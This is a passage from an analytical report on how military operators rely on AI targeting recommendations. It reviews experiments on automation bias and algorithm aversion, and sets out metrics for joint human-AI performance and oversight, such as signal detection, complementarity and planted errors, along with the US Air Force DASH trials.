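| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge. On this account, beginners know enough to be impressed by AI but too little to recognise its limits.

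The curve is only suggestive, because it measures how often people switched their answers, not how often they were wrong to switch. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, so the fall from 25% to 16% could mean that knowledgeable people resisted more bad advice or that they rejected more good advice. Another result favours the first explanation: among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background used AI advice more accurately, with accuracy rising from about 50% to nearly 70%. The top of the knowledge curve is less certain, because only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly.

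All of these participants were members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to think that people who identify aircraft for a living would respond differently. But the average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two answers. A trained operator usually has a better basis for accepting or rejecting advice than someone who is guessing.

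Kahn and colleagues later tested this assumption by giving the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and comparing them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the civilians in 9.0%. When the AI's advice was wrong, the predicted rate of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background, trust, age and sex.

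Cadets and civilians had nearly identical average scores for trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1). Trust did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice, so a force would have learned little about its operators' mistakes by surveying their trust.

The researchers suspect that West Point's training explains the cadets' better results, but they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also more accurate in the practice rounds, getting 77% right compared with 52% for the civilians, and adjusting for five practice answers may not fully capture a difference in skill. The surveys took place in 2022 and 2025, and AI became much more familiar in between. The cadets are also future officers in their early twenties, and none had spent a year working with a targeting system.

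The paper's figures for the opposite error, rejecting correct AI advice, are more doubtful. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets did this in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. But 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have had AI advice. The paper's total is 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and changed nothing would then count as having rejected correct advice. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

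### Soldiers who ignored the machine

Two other experiments with military participants found little sign of over-reliance. Dobos and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each trainee played a gunner with a remotely controlled weapon, watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, and decided whether to shoot a stranger who approached friendly soldiers. Some clips had labels, either correct or wrong, that imitated the output of object-recognition software.

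The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether cadets chose correctly. The object the stranger carried mattered much more. In one series of clips, cadets were far more likely to decide wrongly when he held a camera than when he held a rifle, which is the kind of mistake an accurate label should prevent.

This null result does not rule out a moderate effect, because with 81 participants the estimates for the labels have wide margins of error. The cadets had also been told that the labels could be wrong, and may have ignored them for that reason.

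In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments with a replica of a decision support system used in targeting. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky says that participants were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than from the software, and that the team found no evidence of automation bias. He cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

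The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, an experimental survey, is the best evidence so far on how serving personnel respond to AI targeting recommendations. It is a reason to be more careful about assuming that soldiers approve whatever a computer proposes. But it compared AI with human intelligence officers, so participants could have approved fewer AI-backed strikes and still have approved too many, if they also trusted the human officers too readily. The decisions were also simulated, so nobody was under fire or waiting for permission to shoot.

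Senior American officers also express caution, though this evidence concerns trust. Lushenko's *Trust but Verify* (Modern War Institute, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. In a conjoint experiment, the officers judged invented systems that varied in nine features, which let Lushenko isolate the effect of each feature. They placed more trust in AI that served non-lethal purposes, was more precise, left some control to people and came under international oversight. Overall, they doubted the merits of human-machine teaming in a hypothetical war with a near-peer adversary.

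Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, so his definition of trust includes part of reliance. His respondents reported how they felt about hypothetical systems, and the study did not measure how they acted on answers from a real one.

The flight experiments and the newer military ones may conflict largely because their aids differed in reliability. The students in the simulator had a very reliable aid. In the aircraft task, the advice was designed to be right and wrong equally often, so even an adviser described as extensively tested was wrong about half the time. The Australian clips also had as many wrong labels as correct ones. It makes sense to ignore such an adviser, particularly when people can see the wing or the rifle themselves. A few minutes of trials can't reproduce the experience of an operator whose system has been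 right 200 times this week.

The newer experiments also provide little evidence about errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues note that their design could detect only errors of commission, because participants never had the chance to act without a prompt. In the Australian and Israeli experiments, the researchers showed participants the person or the proposed strike, so nobody had to search for a target.

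### Fluent explanations from language models

A language model can write a clear, well-organised case for a wrong answer. In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 participants a model's answers to factual questions and varied whether the answers came with explanations and sources. Explanations made people rely more on the model, whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

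*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its standard explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

Neither experiment involved soldiers, and an intelligence officer may well be less swayed by good prose. But the experiments asked questions whose answers could be looked up. An officer can't look up an enemy commander's intentions, and so may have to judge the model's answer mostly by how well it is written. Sources would help here too, if the officer has time to open them.

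### What the remedies achieve and cost

Explanations are the most popular remedy. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information eliminated the gap between the software and the human officers, according to Shereshevsky. The abstract that Schneier reproduces also reports that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation. These results are encouraging if the problem is that operators rely on AI too little. However, greater willingness to approve a strike is an improvement only when the target is sound, and the language model experiment shows that explanations can increase acceptance of both good and bad advice.

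The content of an explanation probably matters more than whether one is given. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the best designs prompt people to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely. For targeting, a useful explanation would give the time and source of each image, so that the operator could open it. Opening the images would take longer than reading a paragraph on why the target is probably valid, but the paragraph would be much harder to test.

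The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends showing operators how confident the AI is, which takes them almost no extra time because it adds only a number or a colour to the screen. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that confidence scores helped people trust a model more when it was likely to be right and less when it wasn't. But this did not by itself improve the decisions that people and the model made together. People also need knowledge that the model lacks, or they have nothing to contribute when its confidence is low.

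A confidence display can also mislead. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested, compared with 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. In the experiment, the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of good judgement, and outside the laboratory it would be. But operators who respond sensibly to a claim about reliability still depend on whoever made the claim to be accurate.

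Another remedy makes people think before they accept the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, called such designs cognitive forcing. In an experiment with 199 participants, they compared three of these designs with ordinary AI explanations. The designs required people to make their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, to ask for the suggestion, or to wait for it. Cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance compared with the explanations.

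However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Armed forces can order operators to use an unpopular interface, but operators who find it tiresome may enter a token first answer to get past the screen.

Making operators judge first also takes as long as an unaided judgement, which could use most of the two minutes available per target at the highest rates. It may encourage them to defend their first answer too. Every participant in the aircraft experiments answered before receiving advice, which might explain some of their reluctance to switch, although no group saw the advice first for comparison. A force could reserve the method for strikes near civilians, but it would then need a way to identify those strikes without relying on the same software that might have missed the civilians.

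There is some direct evidence that training operators on an aid's known failures helps. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey gave 24 people an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated industrial process. Those who had experienced the aid's rare failures during training checked its later recommendations more thoroughly, but the training did not entirely remove the risk of over-reliance. Parasuraman and Manzey, however, concluded in their review that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. The two findings are compatible if experiencing failures makes people check more while general warnings do little.

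Warnings may even do harm. If the briefing made the Australian cadets ignore the labels, they lost the help of the correct ones. Operators probably need to know which mistakes a system makes and in what conditions. Teaching them this takes instructors' time and a record of past failures that somebody updates after every software change. A general reminder that AI can be wrong takes less work, but it doesn't help an operator decide which recommendation to doubt.

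Telling operators that they will have to answer for their decisions may not make them more careful. Mosier and colleagues imposed demands for accountability on pilots and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable were significantly more likely to check the automation against other cues, and less likely to make errors. However, the researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, so it might reflect the habits of careful pilots rather than an effect of feeling accountable.

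## How is the performance of a human and an AI together measured?

Joint performance is how well a person and an AI system do a task together. When an operator uses a detection model, the number of mistaken strikes depends on both the model's accuracy and which detections the operator accepts, so two operators can get very different results from the same model.

### One detector and two reviewers

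In a hypothetical area, 100 objects are lawful targets (things the force may legally attack) and 1,000 are not. An AI system flags 90 of the lawful targets and, by mistake, 50 of the other objects. A reviewer then accepts or rejects each of the 140 flags.

The system is right about 1,040 of the 1,100 objects, so its supplier could honestly advertise an accuracy of almost 95%. But 950 of those are objects it correctly did not flag, and a system that never flagged anything would still be right 91% of the time. The reviewer sees only the flagged objects, and the system is right about just 64% of them.

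Suppose an AI flags 140 targets, of which 90 are lawful. A careful reviewer accepts 80% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones, which gives 72 lawful targets and 5 mistakes, so 94% of the approvals are right. A reviewer who approves out of habit accepts 90% of the flags whether they are true or false. This gives 81 lawful targets and 45 mistakes, so 64% of the approvals are right, the same share as before the review.

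The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) defines effective oversight as human involvement that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. A reviewer who approves AI recommendations out of habit does not provide effective oversight by that definition, even though the records would show that a person approved every strike.

Neither reviewer sees the 10 lawful targets that the system missed. A force that scores only the flagged objects won't know about them. To find them, someone would have to search the 960 unflagged objects, and a random check of 96 would find one missed target on average.

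The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common targets are. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of breast cancer screening. If a test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, but only 1% of the women have cancer, about 7% of those who test positive have the disease.

If the force moved the same AI system to a town with 1,000 other objects and only 10 lawful targets, the system would flag 9 targets and 50 other objects, so about 15% of its flags would be right. Even the careful reviewer's approvals would be right only about 59% of the time. A figure measured in a tank battle is therefore weak evidence of how the same system and people will perform in a town.

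### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory is a standard way to analyse decisions about whether something is present. It sorts every decision into one of four outcomes, given here with the AI system's numbers:

- **Hit:** a lawful target that the system flags (90).
- **Miss:** a lawful target that it doesn't flag (10).
- **False alarm:** another object that it flags (50).
- **Correct rejection:** another object that it doesn't flag (950).

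The hit rate is the share of lawful targets flagged, here 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of other objects flagged, here 5%.

The theory separates two reasons these rates might change. Sensitivity is the ability to tell targets from other objects. The decision threshold is the amount of evidence someone requires before saying yes. An analyst who becomes more cautious after a bad strike raises the threshold, which reduces both false alarms and hits but doesn't make the analyst better at telling a barracks from a school.

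*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies this to weapon systems, with a separate sensitivity and threshold for the human and the machine. The usual formulas, as Benk and Miller (2026) give them in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, are:

sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold: c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. Z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. If d′ is 0, the person can't tell targets from other objects. A positive c means the person leans towards answering "no", and a negative c means they lean towards "yes".

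The careful reviewer's decisions about flags have an H of 80% and an F of 10%, which gives a d′ of 2.12 and a c of 0.22. The habitual reviewer has a d′ of 0 and a c of −1.28. Telling this reviewer to be stricter would raise c but wouldn't help. If the reviewer accepted only half of the flags, without distinguishing true flags from false ones, 64% of the approvals would be right.

Benk and Miller's experiment shows that measuring accuracy alone can miss a change in threshold, the amount of evidence a person needs before saying yes. They asked 290 people to judge whether a set of words contained a certain theme, with no AI or with one of four kinds of AI help. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations said yes on less evidence than people without AI, and the shift was largest when an explanation came with the recommendation. People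 who knew more about the task were better at it, but their thresholds were no different. In targeting, such a shift could lead to fewer missed targets but more strikes on the wrong object, with the same total number of errors.

Benk and Miller call this a "hidden bias", which may be too harsh. The people without AI had leaned towards "no", so a lower threshold could have been an improvement, depending on how serious each kind of error is. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that the best reviewer uses two thresholds, a lower one for objects the system has flagged and a higher one for the rest. A reviewer can reasonably need less evidence after a flag from a good system, but risks lowering the threshold more than the system's reliability justifies.

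### Complementarity

A person and an AI system achieve complementarity when together they outperform the better of the two alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, write the condition as:

P(human and AI) > max[P(human), P(AI)]

The evaluator chooses how to measure performance (P). *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes a weak test of whether people do better with AI than without it. People can pass this test by always following an AI that is more accurate than they are, but then it isn't clear why a person should be involved, apart from ethical and legal reasons.

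To check for complementarity in the example, the evaluator needs to know how the careful reviewer would do without the AI. Suppose the reviewer judges all 1,100 objects with the same 80% hit rate and 10% false-alarm rate. This assumption is generous, because the reviewer would have to judge almost eight times as many objects as with the AI. "AI alone" in the table means the force accepts every flag.

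| Who decides | Lawful targets accepted | Lawful targets lost | Other objects accepted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Careful reviewer alone | 80 | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| AI and careful reviewer | 72 | 28 | 5 | 33 |
| AI and habitual reviewer | 81 | 19 | 45 | 64 |

The AI and the careful reviewer achieve complementarity because together they make fewer total errors than either makes alone. They do so even though the reviewer alone makes many more errors than the AI. The AI and the habitual reviewer together make slightly more errors than the AI alone.

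By hit rate, however, the AI and the careful reviewer do worse together than either would alone. They accept 72 lawful targets, fewer than either would separately, because both must now approve each object. A claim of complementarity therefore means little unless the evaluator specifies how much each kind of error counts. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity in terms of losses, and a force could use such a definition to give some errors more weight than others. In the example, adding the careful reviewer improves on the AI alone as long as one mistaken approval is at least 0.4 times as bad as one lost target, which is an easy condition to meet when a mistaken approval could kill civilians.

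### When the reviewer shares the machine's errors

The careful reviewer is so valuable because the reviewer and the AI make different mistakes. For a strike on the wrong object, the AI must flag it and the reviewer must accept the flag, so:

joint false-alarm rate = AI's false-alarm rate × chance that the reviewer accepts a false flag

With the careful reviewer this is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, which is 5 of the 1,000 other objects. The reviewer's general error rate may be a poor estimate of the second factor, because false flags are the objects that misled the AI, and they may mislead the reviewer too.

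Suppose a database still lists a building as a barracks, although it became a clinic two years ago. The AI flags the building partly because of that entry. The reviewer checks the flag against the same database and finds the same entry, which seems to confirm it. A second reviewer who consults that entry would add little to the check.

Dongxin Guo, Jikun Wu and Siu-Ming Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give a formula for how often two decision-makers are both wrong. If h is the human's error rate, m the machine's error rate and ρ the correlation between their errors, then:

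P(both wrong) = h × m + ρ × √[h(1 − h) × m(1 − m)]

When ρ is 0, their errors are independent and the second term is also 0. The table applies the formula to the 1,000 objects that are not lawful targets, with an error rate of 10% for the reviewer and 5% for the AI. For simplicity, it keeps the number of correct approvals at 72.

| Correlation between errors | False flags accepted | Joint false-alarm rate | Approvals that are right |
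|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 50 (10%) | 0.5% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 18 of 50 (36%) | 1.8% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 31 of 50 (62%) | 3.1% | 70% |

At a correlation just under 0.7, the reviewer would accept all 50 false flags. Yet the reviewer misjudges 10% of the 1,000 objects in every row, so a test on randomly chosen objects would give the same score whatever the correlation. To estimate the correlation, a force needs the reviewer and the AI to judge the same objects separately. To reduce it, the reviewer needs evidence that the AI didn't use, such as a newer image or a phone call to someone who knows the town.

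### Switching to right advice and resisting wrong advice

Hits and false alarms describe the final decisions, but they don't reveal whether the AI changed anyone's mind. An operator who wrongly approves a target might have done so without the AI. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to decide first, then show them the advice and let them revise their answer. They use two ratios:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
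- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the original answer.

Suppose an operator judges 40 objects before seeing the AI's advice. The operator and the AI agree on 24 of them, and both are right about 22 of those. They disagree on the other 16. The AI is right about 10 of the 16, and the operator switches to the AI's answer in 6 of those 10, so relative AI reliance is 60%. The operator's first answer is right for the remaining 6, and the operator keeps it in 3 of them, so relative self-reliance is 50%.

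The operator had 28 right answers before seeing the AI's advice and 31 after, while the AI had 32. The advice helped, but the operator would have done better to accept all of it.

The ratios leave out the 24 cases in which the person's first answer matched the AI's, because a final answer that matches both doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI. The older practice, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) calls the "traditional view", includes these cases. It counts any wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the person gave that answer before seeing the advice.

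The two ratios need to be read together. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice that was wrong half the time. Without explanations, participants switched to right advice in about 30% of the relevant cases and resisted wrong advice in about 72%. They therefore followed wrong advice about 28% of the time, almost as often as right advice, and seem to have mostly kept their first answers whatever the advice was. The researchers instead took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With explanations, participants followed right advice in 39% of the relevant cases and wrong advice in 31%, which suggests they were slightly better at telling the two apart.

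This comparison is another use of signal detection, in which right advice is the signal and following it is a hit. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses this approach to separate people's ability to tell right advice from wrong from their general tendency to accept it. A single combined score loses that distinction. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. The paper warns against concluding that people became better at telling correct advice from incorrect, because the effect of explanations on following advice did not measurably differ between the two.

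### How much was lost, and why

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), Ziyang Guo, Yifan Wu and colleagues measure how much a person's score falls when the person follows the AI too often, too rarely or in the wrong cases. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI. They then compare the person's score with three other scores. The numbers below continue the example of 40 objects.

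- **Baseline (32 right):** the better of always following the AI and always following the person's first answer. Here it is the AI's score.
- **Benchmark (38 right):** the best score available to someone who chooses between the two answers case by case and makes ideal use of the information. Here it is the 22 shared right answers plus all 16 disagreements.
- **Best score at the person's own reliance level (37 right):** the operator followed the AI in 9 of the 16 disagreements. Someone who also followed it 9 times, but always in the best cases, would get 15 of the 16 right.

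The operator got 31 right, 7 fewer than the benchmark. One of those 7 was lost because the operator followed the AI too rarely, 9 times instead of 10, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 6 were lost because the operator followed the AI in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. To compare different tasks, they divide each loss by the gap between baseline and benchmark, which is 6 here. The operator's reliance loss is therefore 17% and the discrimination loss 100%.

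The distinction helps an instructor decide what to fix. This operator missed many good recommendations and could accept more of them by trusting the system more, but would also accept more bad ones without learning when the system is wrong.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). The original researchers suspected over-reliance, because explanations helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. In the reanalysis, participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this only slightly reduced their performance. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on.

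Another reanalysis shows why the benchmark is worth calculating before a trial. In an experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfect decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the participants' answers, so training or interface design could not have produced much complementarity.

However, the benchmark is hard to determine exactly. The figure of 38 assumes that the operator had enough information to settle every disagreement correctly. If the images were too blurred for that, the benchmark could be as low as 32, and the best policy would be to accept all the AI's answers. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate a high and a low estimate. Their method also assumes that the person chooses between two answers, whereas an operator can sometimes ask for another image and decide later.

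The method scores decisions by their payoff, so it can penalize a strike on a clinic far more than a lost target. Someone in the force still has to choose these weights, and the results may depend heavily on that choice.

### Workload, awareness and trust

Evaluators also measure the operator's state of mind. These measures can help explain good or bad joint performance, but they are poor substitutes for measuring it.

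*Workload* is how much effort the task demands. In the best-known questionnaire, NASA's Task Load Index, people rate factors such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Evaluators can also give people a small second task, such as pressing a button when a light comes on, and measure how much more slowly they respond. A low workload score may mean that the interface made checking easier or that the operator stopped checking. The habitual reviewer, for example, would probably report a light workload. Time per decision is ambiguous in the same way. In Benk and Miller's experiment, one group took about 49 seconds per decision and another about 29, with no significant difference in accuracy.

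*Situation awareness* means knowing what is around, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. In a common test, the evaluator freezes a simulation, blanks the screens and asks questions such as where the nearest ambulance is. This test is more objective than a questionnaire, but it interrupts the work, so it suits exercises better than operations. The evaluator also needs to compare the answers with what is really there, because an operator who remembers every mark on the screen would still not know about the 10 lawful targets the system missed.

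Trust questionnaires are popular because they are cheap, but they predict behaviour only moderately well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much people said they relied on an AI system explained about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. Schemmer and colleagues found almost identical trust in their two groups (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale), although one group was clearly more likely to switch to the AI's advice when it was right. Even a questionnaire that perfectly predicted how often people follow advice wouldn't show whether they follow it in the right cases.

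### Planting known errors

Evaluators can test more directly whether operators actually check the AI's flags by putting known errors in the queue. Airport security uses a version of this called threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. In targeting, an evaluator could add 20 flags on objects known to be civilian. A careful reviewer would accept about 2 of them, while a reviewer who approves flags out of habit would accept about 18.

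The evaluator must also count how many correct flags the reviewer rejects, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) therefore treats oversight as a signal detection task in which the reviewer must detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) scores planted errors this way for language models that oversee recommendations. It points out that a reviewer can become more accurate either by getting better at telling correct outputs from errors or by becoming more suspicious.

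A small test can reveal a bad reviewer, but passing one isn't enough to show that a reviewer is good. A reviewer who rejects all 20 planted errors could still accept up to 14% of such errors, at the usual 95% confidence level. Rejecting 100 out of 100 would lower that limit to about 3%, but at two minutes each, the planted cases would take the reviewer more than three hours.

The planted errors also have to resemble the system's real ones. A flag on an obvious school bus tests only whether the reviewer is paying attention. To test whether the reviewer repeats the AI's errors, the evaluator could leave a wrong entry in a database they both use and see whether the reviewer checks another source. To test whether the reviewer notices targets the AI has missed, the evaluator could remove the flags from a few real targets, provided the reviewer can see the unmarked picture. These tests should be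 run in exercises or on a separate copy of the queue, because a planted target must never reach a crew that could fire on it.

### What to record before the advice appears

Several of these measures are impossible to calculate unless the person commits to an answer before seeing what the AI recommends.

| Measure | Does it need the person's judgement before the advice? |
|---|---|
| Joint hits and false alarms | No |
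| Reviewer's sensitivity and threshold for flags | No |
| Complementarity | It needs unaided performance, which a comparable group without the AI can supply |
| Correlation between errors | Yes, on the same cases and without sight of the AI's answer |
| The two reliance ratios | Yes |
| Reliance loss and discrimination loss | Yes |
| Workload, situation awareness and trust | No |
| Planted errors | No |

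Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed recorded people's own judgement before showing them the AI's advice. Targeting software often doesn't allow for this. Maven draws its yellow box on the video before the analyst has formed a view, so its logs could record that the analyst accepted the box, but not what the analyst would have concluded without it.

A force could hide the boxes in a random sample of cases until the operator has made a judgement. This takes extra time and may change the behaviour the force wants to measure. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which some people predicted whether a defendant would be re-arrested before seeing the AI's prediction, while others saw it from the start. Those who judged first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. The sample might therefore make operators' everyday reliance look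 better than it is.

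## Do a human and an AI together do better than either alone?

On average, people working with AI do better than people working alone, but not as well as the better of the person or the AI alone. Complementarity, in which the pair outperforms both, is much harder to achieve than an improvement on the person's own performance.

### What 106 experiments found

The best-known evidence is a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. The experiments yielded 370 comparisons on many different scales, so the researchers converted them all to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.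 By convention, a g of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person with AI would beat about 74% of people without it. But people with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever did better in the same experiment. Results varied a great deal, depending partly on the type of task and on whether the person or the AI was stronger.

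| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 |
| AI stronger than the person | −0.54 |
| Person stronger than the AI | +0.46 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of answers, as an analyst does when confirming or rejecting a label. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text, an image or, arguably, a plan of attack. The gain for creation tasks is based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant.

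Whether the human or the AI was better alone made a bigger difference. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 69%.

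Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The hotel figures fit this. A review is either real or fake, so people who are right 55% of the time do barely better than guessing. Someone who guesses will be right in about half of the cases the AI gets wrong, but can't tell which cases those are.

Comparing the team with the better of the human and the AI is a little harsh on the team. The researchers identified the better performer after each experiment, whereas a military force has to predict whether its analysts or its software will do better. When the two score nearly the same, luck also helps determine which comes out ahead, and the winner's score overstates its ability. That overstatement is probably too small to explain a loss of 0.54.

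In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as Maven's users do. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those showed an average gain of 0.22 over the better of the two working alone, but the margin of error runs from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference, although researchers had studied both heavily.

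### Newer models

Most of the AI in those experiments classified or predicted things rather than generating text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers and almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that had also tested the AI alone, they again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35. Removing eight unusual experiments reduces that loss to 0.20.

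The loss looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap. The evidence that teaming up helps on tasks at which people are stronger has weakened. On those tasks, the combination does better than either alone only if it beats the person. In the newer experiments, the combination beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was. The result with the birds may therefore be less typical than it seemed in 2024.

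Dividing the work between the human and the AI was associated with better results on both comparisons. Explanations were associated with better results only in the comparison with people alone. People tend to accept advice more readily when it is explained, whether or not it is right, so this gain may only mean that the AI was usually more accurate than they were. Vaccaro and colleagues call these findings exploratory because experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways.

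AI agents carried out nearly all of the new review, from finding papers to extracting numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from a different company checked another 30. That model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and found no wrong numbers in the extracted data. Vaccaro and colleagues call their own checking a sanity check, which seems right given that the review processed over 15,000 records.

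The review also covers only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review is slow, so many of the models in it must be weaker than those in use by late 2026. Stronger models would presumably raise the scores of people working with AI. They would also outperform people on more tasks, and on tasks where the AI is better, adding a person has usually brought the combined score below the AI's alone.

### The DASH trials

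The closest military counterpart to these experiments is a series of US Air Force trials called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week trial in Las Vegas, companies and a team of military programmers build AI tools while battle managers test them in simulated combat. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that the Air Force divides command and control into 52 separate decisions, and that each of the 2025 trials dealt with one of them. The main claim from the first trial, in April 2025, was that AI made battle staff decision-making seven times faster, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

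DASH 2, in July 2025, was about choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target. Major General Robert Claude represented the Space Force on the team that ran it. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he says that the software generated 10 options in roughly 8 seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three. But he adds that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, it might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud over the target.

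Other official figures for the same trial are hard to reconcile with Claude's. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that the machines were sixteen times as fast as people, but Claude's times of 8 seconds and 16 minutes make them 120 times as fast. Ohlund may have been measuring a longer part of the task. The Air Force's release, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the machines produced 30 times as many options as human teams, while Claude's numbers give about three times as many. The release also reports that the software was on a par with people for accuracy. One company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and Ohlund said that a single fix would have raised this above 90%.

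DASH 3 followed in September 2025, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. Operators and AI tools each drafted courses of action, such as a route for a bomber and the refuelling, surveillance and jamming it would need. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The tools took under a minute, and the best of them reached 97%, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

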